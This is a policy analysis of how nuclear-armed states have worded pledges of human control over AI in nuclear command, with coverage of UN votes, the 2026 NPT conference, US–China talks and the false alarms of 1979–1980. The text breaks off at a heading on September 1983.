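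Russia made a firmer statement in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, translates the main passage as saying that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", and that this approach is "an absolute constant" regardless of technological progress. The commentary welcomes the passage as apparently new for Russia and as a possible area of agreement among NPT members.

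"In the field of nuclear weapons" is the broadest phrase in any of the pledges and could easily include early warning, but the word "decisive" narrows the pledge. Software could gather, rank and summarise everything a leader sees, and the human role would still be decisive if the leader had the last word. The passage also mentions strict "control" by the highest leadership in one English version, but strict "oversight" in the Arms Control Association's machine translation. The Russian word *kontrol* can mean either, which probably explains the difference. In English, however, "oversight" suggests a human on the loop, while "control" suggests something closer to a human in the loop.

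The broad wording allows Russia to keep Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, and still maintain that human judgement is decisive, because the system's duty officers are human. Perimeter is harder to reconcile with the statement that the president takes the decision, unless switching the system on in advance counts as taking it.

The table applies each formula to the AI summary.

| Text | What people are to control | Does it restrict the AI summary? |
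|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | The weapons, politically | No |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, if the summary is "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, with a human in the loop | Yes, if the summary is "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use weapons | No |
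| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | No |
| Pakistan's UN submission | Decisions to use weapons, "meaningfully" | Depends on "meaningful" |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Relevant weapons systems | Probably not |
| India, February 2026 | The decision to use weapons | No |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | The field of nuclear weapons, "decisively" | Probably not |
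| US NPT report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the decision | Yes, though perhaps only by requiring one person in the process |

Only the joint working paper and the two American policy statements clearly reach the summary, and an officer's quick approval might satisfy all three.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise. In October 2025, Su and colleagues listed India, Israel, North Korea and Russia as nuclear-armed states without a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. India and Russia have since made statements on the subject. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

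Israel is willing to discuss military AI in general, and it sent its views for the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). But it could hardly promise human control over nuclear weapons that it does not officially acknowledge, so its silence on the subject is weak evidence about how it would make a nuclear decision. North Korea, which is not on the list of states that sent views, has no such reason for silence because it advertises its arsenal.

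### The nuclear sentence that the United States dropped in 2023

In February 2023 the United States published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding principles for other states to endorse. The draft repeated the promise of "human control and involvement" from the 2022 working paper, but the version that the United States opened for endorsement that November omitted it. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the November 2023 version.

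The public explanation, Su and colleagues report, was that consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Their later report gives a more specific reason. Officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected in private that a principle of human control might lend legitimacy to human decisions to use nuclear weapons. A rule that only people may order a nuclear strike can suggest that a strike is acceptable when people order it, and a government that considers any nuclear use unlawful would not want to sign such a rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross finds it "extremely doubtful" that nuclear weapons could ever be used in line with the laws of war.

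The two explanations are compatible, but the second depends on what was said in closed meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how many governments objected or how strongly. If the second is right, the resistance came from states that the sentence would not have constrained. One answer to their objection is that installing locks to prevent an accidental launch does not imply approval of a deliberate one. A declaration could also state that human control does not make nuclear use lawful. The wording returned in the 2024 REAIM summit text, which suggests that many governments could accept it.

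### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. According to a 2024 UN summary that Su and colleagues cite, states in that debate consider that humans need enough information about a weapon's capabilities and its surroundings, and that operators must be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's targets and area of use, change its mission and switch it off.

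The requirement for enough information would matter a great deal in nuclear warning. A president who did not know that a language model had written the summary, or that it might omit the fact that a radar had reported nothing, would arguably lack meaningful control even with sole authority to launch.

Russia accepts the term "human control" but objects to calling it "meaningful". In a submission to the United Nations on AI weapons in general, the Russian Federation said it was inappropriate to introduce "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and several similar terms, because they "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion. In a June 2026 position paper, the Russian Federation (2026) raised a similar objection to "responsible" use of AI, on the grounds that nobody has settled who decides whether a state is responsible, or by what criteria.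 Russia also suspects that a group of leading countries wants rules that would hold back the others.

The legal complaint has some merit, because no treaty defines "meaningful human control" and Western governments do not agree on a standard. Britain holds that the right degree of human involvement varies with the weapon and the context, while the United States prefers the term "judgement".

Russia's own account of human control, however, excludes very little. The submission leaves the forms of control to each state and allows means "other than direct control", including better reliability, testing in realistic conditions, trained operators and supervision of the production process. It says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, but the English text does not specify whether that system has to include a person. If Russia's list applied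 to nuclear warning, engineers could test a summarising model thoroughly, give it to trained staff and describe it as under human control, even if nobody compared its summaries with the sensor data. Russia also counts greater reliability as a form of control, although it rejects "reliability" as a concept for international discussion.

Russia's June 2026 paper calls it premature to discuss restrictions before states agree on a "basic language", including a definition of AI. Russia proposes talks on terminology, so it has not refused to engage, but this order would let a state postpone restrictions indefinitely by rejecting each proposed term. Su and colleagues note that some analysts attribute Russia's position to a wish for strategic advantage. The documents are consistent with that explanation, but also with a sincere distrust of rules written by rivals.

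### Whether the vagueness helps

Vague wording lets governments agree without first settling what they mean. Biden and Xi could endorse human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons even though their countries have very different command systems and disclose very different amounts about them. Neither had to describe its computer systems or accept inspections. Such a promise is also easy to repeat, and repetition can turn it into an expectation. Su and colleagues judge that the P5 have broadly accepted human control over nuclear decisions as an implicit norm, despite having no joint declaration on it. A future government that wanted to hand the decision to a machine would have to openly contradict its predecessors.

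The pledges give this argument some support. In 2022 only three nuclear-armed states promised human control over "informing and executing". China agreed to the shorter formula about the decision in 2024, and India used a version of it in 2026. This does not prove that the narrower wording persuaded them, since neither government has explained why it did not adopt the longer one. The 2023 sentence was also vague, but it failed for reasons unrelated to its precision.

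Critics reply that the promise covers the wrong step. None of the nine governments has announced a wish to let software decide on nuclear war, so they give up nothing by banning it. Militaries want AI that sorts warnings, ranks options and speeds up human decisions, and almost all the pledges allow it. STRATCOM's stated aim of using AI to accelerate human decision-making is compatible with every formula in the table. A leader swayed by automation bias would still comply fully with the Biden–Xi statement. Two analysts quoted by Su and colleagues call commitments without benchmarks or a governance framework "little more than an illusion of safety".

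The critics are right about the AI summary, but as the defenders say, an outright transfer of the decision to a machine is also worth ruling out, even if no government now plans one. The more serious problem is that the governments have not built on the general principle of human control. The Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

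The governments that sponsored the 2022 working paper could start by publishing a list of the actions they consider critical to informing a decision. The list might include judging whether two sensors agree, stating how likely it is that an attack is under way and choosing which options to show the president. For each action, the governments could specify whether a person must perform it, must approve it or need only be able to stop it. This would not reveal how any sensor works, though it would give rivals some idea of which actions software already performs.

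### From the text to the command centre

A published pledge is good evidence of what a government was willing to promise at the time, and repetition strengthens that evidence. The American wording on informing and executing decisions appeared under Biden and again under Trump. Since the Trump administration discarded much of Biden's AI policy, the wording it kept probably reflects a settled view in the nuclear establishment rather than one president's preference. Small differences in wording are weaker evidence because drafters copy, shorten and translate, so a missing phrase may reflect a dispute or have no significance.

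Outsiders cannot check pledges of human control against what happens in a warning centre. They have no procedure, test result or software description to compare with Russia's statement that it "ensures" decisive human judgement, or with the United States' statement that it will "retain" a human in the loop. Governments sometimes add a little detail. The United States held a voluntary side event at the 2026 conference to discuss its national report. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, the British defence ministry answered that research to identify and reduce the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. The answer shows that officials take the problem seriously, but not whether they have put any model into use.

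India's February statement mentions a national framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, with principles such as reliability, safety and transparency. It does not connect the framework to nuclear command, and the promise about nuclear decisions comes in a separate paragraph. Ballawar takes the framework as evidence that India is turning its norms into institutional practice. That may be true of military AI in general, but the statement does not show that it is true of nuclear decisions.

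The exact wording of these promises would matter most if evidence emerged of how states use AI in their nuclear forces. Suppose a leaked manual showed an AI summary going straight to the American president, with no officer reading it first. Other governments could fairly accuse the United States of breaking its promise as worded in 2022 and 2026. If a leak showed the same practice in China, the Chinese government could reply that Xi had promised human control over the decision, and that a human had made it.

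## What votes and negotiations show about the political obstacles

Most nuclear-armed states have held back in negotiations on human control, where they have to accept language chosen by other states and cannot word a promise to suit themselves. None of the nine supported the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, and a reference to human control was dropped from the draft conclusions of the 2026 NPT conference. The United States and China continue to discuss military AI, but mostly in general terms.

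### Resolution 80/23

In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to affirm that command systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

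The resolution has no legal force and does not ban any use of AI. Governments would report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so they could keep any detail secret. But the resolution is broader than most national pledges, because its demand covers not only the decision to launch but the whole command system, including software that summarises warnings for a leader.

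The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

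The Assembly also voted that day on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. Comparing the three votes helps narrow down what each nuclear-armed state objected to. The UN summary lists only the states that opposed or abstained, so "not opposed" in the table means a state voted in favour or did not vote.

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
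| Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Against | Against | Against |
| France, United Kingdom | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| China | Abstained | Not opposed | Abstained |
| India, Pakistan | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| Result (for, against, abstaining) | 118, 9, 44 | 167, 5, 5 | 164, 6, 7 |

Of the three resolutions, France and Britain opposed only the nuclear one, so their objection probably concerned nuclear weapons, or the wording of this text, rather than UN debate on military AI. The United States opposed all three. Klare points out that it had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, when Biden was president. It explained the change by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That general hostility to international rules on AI could also account for its vote on the nuclear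 text, without any change in nuclear policy.

A fourth vote that day, on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, gives a hint about American allies' positions. That resolution passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. It received almost the same support as the AI text, but five times as many votes against and far fewer abstentions. Although the totals do not prove it, many governments that rely on American nuclear protection probably opposed the ban treaty but only abstained on AI, since they could defend nuclear deterrence without wanting to vote against human control.

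### The reasons governments gave

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly promised human control in 2022. According to a summary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, they said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The text does omit those benefits. Its preamble lists the risks of malfunction, intrusion, bias and "hallucinations", which are false outputs that a model presents as fact, but the only benefits it mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification.

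The complaint is less convincing as a reason for voting no. A sentence about benefits would not have changed what the Assembly asked states to do, and the resolution already allows AI in command systems as long as humans control them. The sponsors also built on the governments' own words, since the preamble takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and of the French and British promise on informing and executing decisions. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. A resolution that listed only dangers would be easy to quote against a modernisation programme, so the three governments had some reason to care about its balance.

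Russia argued instead that the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. China abstained, although its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks outside command systems and did not account for how much states differ in managing these systems and in what they disclose about them. The first point matters more to a country with a small arsenal, which has to worry about an enemy using AI to find its launchers.

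India's position shows that a general statement can be a poor predictor of a vote. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), recounts that India told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI. A few weeks later, India abstained on the nuclear resolution.

The AI votes that drew attention at the Assembly's 2026 session were on related subjects rather than AI in nuclear forces. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records broad support for another resolution on those weapons. In November, Russia won a committee vote for its own resolution on governing AI, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the text leaves out military uses. Russia is evidently willing to promote UN principles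 for civilian AI while leaving military AI to other forums.

### The 2026 NPT conference

The NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. It works by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 191 parties can block an agreed document. The first draft of the conclusions referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against the risks of emerging technologies, including interference with command systems. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth revision contained neither passage. It had more than the first draft on crisis communications and on discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

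Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, holds Russia responsible, reporting that it alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts and insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless", and that the final version dropped the subject entirely. Rauf's paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the last two drafts is good evidence of what disappeared and when. But the drafts do not record who objected, so the claim that Russia was alone depends on Rauf's account of the negotiations.

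Other reporting makes the claim plausible. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that two more paragraphs, one on North Korea's weapons and one on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, were cut in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. But they also describe all five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United States said at the close of the conference that it had been ready to accept the final draft, so it evidently did not regard the missing passage on human control as essential.

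In its national report to the same conference, Russia called decisive human involvement in nuclear matters an "absolute constant", yet it reportedly resisted a collective sentence on the subject. France, Britain and the United States had done much the same six months earlier, when they voted against the Assembly's version despite having affirmed human control themselves. All four governments seem more comfortable with promises that each can interpret alone.

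The conference failed because of a separate dispute over Iran. Paragraph 15 of the final draft included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward.

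The passage had already been removed, so AI did not cause the failure, and success would not have produced a commitment to human control. But the treaty's members lost a chance to question the nuclear-weapon states about their national reports, which the final draft would have opened to in-person discussion at the next conference, in 2031. The American and Russian reports both contain statements on human control, and other governments could have asked what these meant in practice. Rauf reports that a late change moved the discussions from open sessions to private ones, so the public might not have heard the answers.

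### Talks among the nuclear-weapon states

Russia argues that the nuclear-weapon states should talk first, which they could do through the P5 process, a series of meetings that the five states began in 2009. The process has produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms and, in January 2022, a joint statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". AI would be a natural addition to its agenda, and the glossary is an obvious place for the definitions that Russia wants to settle before discussing restrictions.

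But the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT disagree about the purpose of such talks. On 21 May 2026, France, the United Kingdom and the United States urged all five to hold "multilateral strategic stability talks" on transparency and concrete ways to reduce risk. China had already rejected the idea. Its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, told the NPT conference that the proposal was an attempt by the United States to shift its own "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such attempts.

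China's reluctance stems from its smaller arsenal. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Talks that begin with human control could move on to warhead numbers, where China has less reason to accept limits. China and Russia in turn blamed the United States for not negotiating a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026.

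The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. The dialogue could include AI, but France and Britain, which have made the most detailed promises on the subject, were not at the meeting.

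### REAIM after 2024

The REAIM summits avoid the need for consensus by letting each government decide whether to endorse the final text. This worked fairly well in Seoul in September 2024, when about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the promise of human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it, but China did not.

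The next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The American withdrawal fits the change in its UN vote on military AI and probably reflects the Trump administration's dislike of international AI rules more than any position on nuclear command. It also shows that a new government can easily withhold support from a voluntary text, which is a weakness of the format.

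### The United States and China

Direct talks between the United States and China have gone further than the multilateral ones. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

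The missing definition matters for nuclear command. Suppose a Chinese warning model misclassified a satellite launch as an attack and an officer caught the error. Telling the United States might prevent a panic if it had noticed Chinese forces going on alert, but it would also reveal a flaw in a secret system. Without an agreed list of events to report, Chinese officials would have a strong reason to stay silent.

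The American government has also limited the scope of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards at that summit and Trump as resisting curbs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of the three-way summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

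The new understanding covers more kinds of military action than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima two years earlier, but it seems to require a smaller human role. The Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though it called for human "control". The new understanding requires only that a human be "involved", which could mean a president weighing the evidence or an operator pressing a key.

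The new understanding shows that the two governments can agree on something while competing hard. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent insisted that the human-involvement principle had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The case for using AI in nuclear command

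Governments that resist limits have reasons besides avoiding scrutiny. The main one, which ORF sets out, is that AI could process information more accurately than people do, improve early warning and reduce false alarms, and so perhaps prevent an accidental launch. AI that kept communications working through an attack could also calm a crisis, because leaders would have less reason to launch immediately if they trusted that their orders would still get through an hour later.

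These benefits would extend to rivals. A mistaken Russian launch would kill Americans no matter how good the American warning system was, so the United States would be safer if Russian software could recognise a false alarm. A rule that kept both countries on older, less accurate software could leave both in more danger.

A system that raises fewer false alarms can still lead to more mistakes, because people may believe it more readily. Suppose a warning centre has ten false alarms in a decade and its officers would wrongly accept each with a probability of 1 per cent. The expected number of wrongly accepted alarms is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. If a new model cuts the false alarms to one, but officers who have learned to trust it would accept that one with a probability of 20 per cent, the expected number doubles to 1 × 0.2, or 0.2. With different numbers the model could reduce the danger, so the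 case for AI depends on how people behave as well as on how accurate the software is.

Governments also expect AI to give them an advantage over their rivals. ORF reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of how American, Chinese and Russian writers discuss AI in nuclear command. American writing emphasises resilience and integrated planning, Chinese writing emphasises better strategic warning, and Russian writing includes support for planning retaliation. ORF concludes that all three lean towards competitive advantage and stronger deterrence. It sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that India is also under pressure. It says India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" as others change their positions, and should upgrade its command systems to make them more resilient.

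How hard it is to reach an agreement depends on what governments believe AI would do for them. If a state expects AI to give it an advantage whatever its rival does, it will adopt AI even when both would be safer without it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a mutual limit would then last only if each side could verify the other's compliance. A state that wants AI only to keep up with its rival might be satisfied with credible assurances that the rival was holding back. Governments that mainly expect AI to reduce false alarms would not want a limit, but they might well share methods for testing warning software. It is not clear from the public record which belief dominates in any government, and offices within the same government may disagree.

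France, Britain and the United States objected that resolution 80/23 was unbalanced because it left out the benefits of AI. Negotiators could at least meet this objection by mentioning them. The phrase "risks and benefits" describes the purpose of the US–China dialogue, and similar wording remained in the last NPT draft. The change would be a small concession for the sponsors and would make it clearer whether the three governments had other objections.

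### Secrecy and the missing experts

The people who would have to write workable rules seldom meet. Military officers know how the command systems work but are not allowed to describe them to outsiders. Private companies build the most capable general-purpose models and know best how these fail, but they do not take part in the NPT conference or the P5 process. Diplomats negotiate in these forums, but many lack access to both kinds of knowledge. A negotiator might therefore accept a commitment on human control without knowing whether their own country's warning centre complies with it, or reject it for fear that the centre does not.

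Secrecy also puts open governments at a disadvantage in negotiations. A state that publishes an account of its AI systems gives critics specifics to attack, which other states can avoid by publishing nothing and simply affirming the principle. Pakistan's complaint that the resolution overlooked differences in disclosure may reflect the opposite worry. Small arsenals depend more on concealment, so equal transparency would disadvantage the states that have them.

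Outsiders have tried to bring the groups together. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists appealed from Rome for governments to work with leading AI developers and researchers to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. That month, Jason Pruet of OpenAI joined arms-control specialists from the United States and Japan on a panel about nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, endorses the appeal and proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit themselves to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball also proposes that their technical experts discuss automatic "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading to escalation, and that their military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use, subject to independent audits.

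The firebreaks look the easiest of these to start with, since engineers could discuss general designs without describing real systems. Regular reports and audits would require far more openness than any of the nine governments has offered. The appeal shows that technologists and arms-control experts can find common ground, but its signatories do not have to defend a secret programme.

### The fear of legitimising nuclear weapons

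Some resistance comes from states without nuclear weapons. In 2023, such states objected to the American sentence on human control because they feared it would make nuclear use by humans seem acceptable. Mexico raised a similar worry at the 2026 NPT conference. In a statement that Rauf quotes, it said that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states "may even serve to idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons".

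The sponsors of resolution 80/23 found wording that many of these states could accept. Each of its requests carries the condition "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble adds that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further at their first review conference on 4 December 2026. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and in the same declaration called it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

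States that want to abolish nuclear weapons can evidently support human control over them in the meantime. The difficulty lies in the surrounding text, where language on abolition reassures non-nuclear states that they are not approving of nuclear weapons but gives nuclear-armed states another reason not to support the document. A short technical document that mentions neither deterrence nor abolition might attract both groups, though each would have to give up wording it cares about.

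### Choosing a forum

Every available forum leaves out important states, lets one participant block progress or produces only voluntary statements.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | How it decides | Main drawback for rules on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All nine | Majority vote | The majority cannot bind the nine |
| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | Consensus | No treaty negotiated since the 1990s |
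| NPT review conference | P5 | Consensus | Excludes four states; next meets in 2031 |
| P5 process | P5 | Consensus | Excludes four states; China rejects wider arms-control talks |
| REAIM | Varies | Voluntary endorsement | China and the United States stayed out in 2026 |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Agreement between the two | Excludes seven states |

The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT are the hardest to include, because NPT conferences cannot assign them obligations. Even resolution 80/23 may not fully cover them, since it urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their policies, and the NPT uses that term only for the P5. India and Pakistan have some of the shortest decision times in the world, so an agreement among the P5 would leave out one of the places where hurried judgements are most dangerous.

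One existing format, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), could include most of these states. The United States launched it in 2019 as an informal discussion among several dozen countries, and India, Israel and Pakistan have taken part. One of its working groups dealt with interim measures to reduce nuclear risks, which could easily cover AI. Because CEND was never meant for negotiations, governments can explore an idea there without committing themselves. But disarmament advocates have distrusted it from the start because it assumes that security conditions must improve before the nuclear powers disarm, which the advocates see as an excuse for delay.

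UN talks on autonomous weapons show the risk of relying on a large consensus forum. Governments have discussed these weapons there for more than a decade. According to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the latest round ended in November with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment to restrain the weapons.

Smaller groups can move faster, and starting with the United States, Russia and China would cover most of the world's nuclear weapons, since the first two hold about 90 per cent of them. But the resulting rules would suit large arsenals, and India or Pakistan might reasonably refuse to adopt terms they had no part in writing. A state can also use the choice of forum to delay. In 2025, Russia sent the question back to the nuclear-weapon states, although it must have known that relations among them were poor.

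### What votes cannot reveal about motives

A vote on a whole resolution combines a government's views on every paragraph. France may have accepted human control but objected to the word "demands", the one-sided list of risks or the references to eliminating nuclear weapons. Abstentions are even harder to interpret. China may have mildly supported the resolution but not wanted to show it while the United States was opposed, or it may have mildly opposed the resolution and preferred not to show that.

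A government's official explanation narrows the possible reasons for its vote, but the government chooses that explanation for an audience. "Premature" and "unbalanced" are standard diplomatic objections that a state can use whether it wants a better text or none. A no vote also does not show that a government has put AI into its warning system or plans to. Its diplomats may oppose a rule that its forces already follow because they want to avoid questions about those forces.

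The Assembly could learn more by voting separately on the paragraph that demands human control, as it often does with disputed passages in other resolutions. States that voted against it could not easily blame the preamble. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could also sponsor their own resolution, using their 2022 wording and a sentence on benefits. China and Russia would then have to respond to the principle of human control, and the three sponsors would answer the suspicion that they never wanted a common text.

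## What false alarms and intelligence errors show about human checks

Governments that promise human control assume that a person can catch a machine's mistake. False alarms are the closest thing to a test of that assumption in real nuclear forces. During the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet alarm of 1983, people caught the mistakes, usually because they had other evidence to check the warnings against and a few minutes to do it. In 2026 an American analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and armed forces were moving before anyone checked the evidence.

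### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

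The false attack also appeared at the Pentagon command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it therefore did not look like a local fault. It also looked like a real war plan, with missiles heading for command centers, bomber bases and silos. An officer who asked only whether the pattern was plausible would have had good reason to believe the attack was real.

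Officers caught the error by checking the warning against sensor data. The best contemporary account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD's computers, and officers there noticed within 60 seconds that the two did not match. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and infrared satellites were working and had detected none. An emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so the officers never convened the higher-level conference that would have included Carter.

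By then some aircraft had taken off, including ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, which left without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also responsible for the system and so had a reason to reassure the president about it.

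Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, gives a more dramatic version in his memoirs. He writes that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to cancel the alarm. The story is second-hand, and its numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles in a later posting by the National Security Archive. Gates may have merged several incidents. Odom took a night-time call on 3 October 1979 about a supposed submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and he listened in on another conference during the alarm of 3 June 1980.

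### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros became twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and poor message design. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off for reasons that remain unclear. The satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action.

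NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. Some crews started their engines again, but this time officers dealt with the alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were both caused by faults between the sensors and the warning screens. An AI model that merged or summarised warning data would sit at the same point in the system, and could hide the separate sensor readings that people used to detect these errors.

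The officers also had enough time to check, at least for an attack from Soviet territory, because the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning. A system that watched for submarine launches near the American coast gave only three to seven minutes. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom told Brzezinski the false report from Oregon had made him wonder how to use the remaining "four or five minutes". A check that took almost six minutes, as in November 1979, could have ended after a submarine-launched missile landed.

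A second sensor is also less useful when the launch is real but harmless. In March 1980 the Pentagon held a threat assessment conference after the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kurile Islands. Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that such launches were not unusual, but that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. More sensors would have confirmed that the missiles existed, but deciding whether they were an attack also required knowledge of Soviet testing habits and the political situation. Agahi warns that AI may lack this kind of context.

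### September 1983: one officer's doubt

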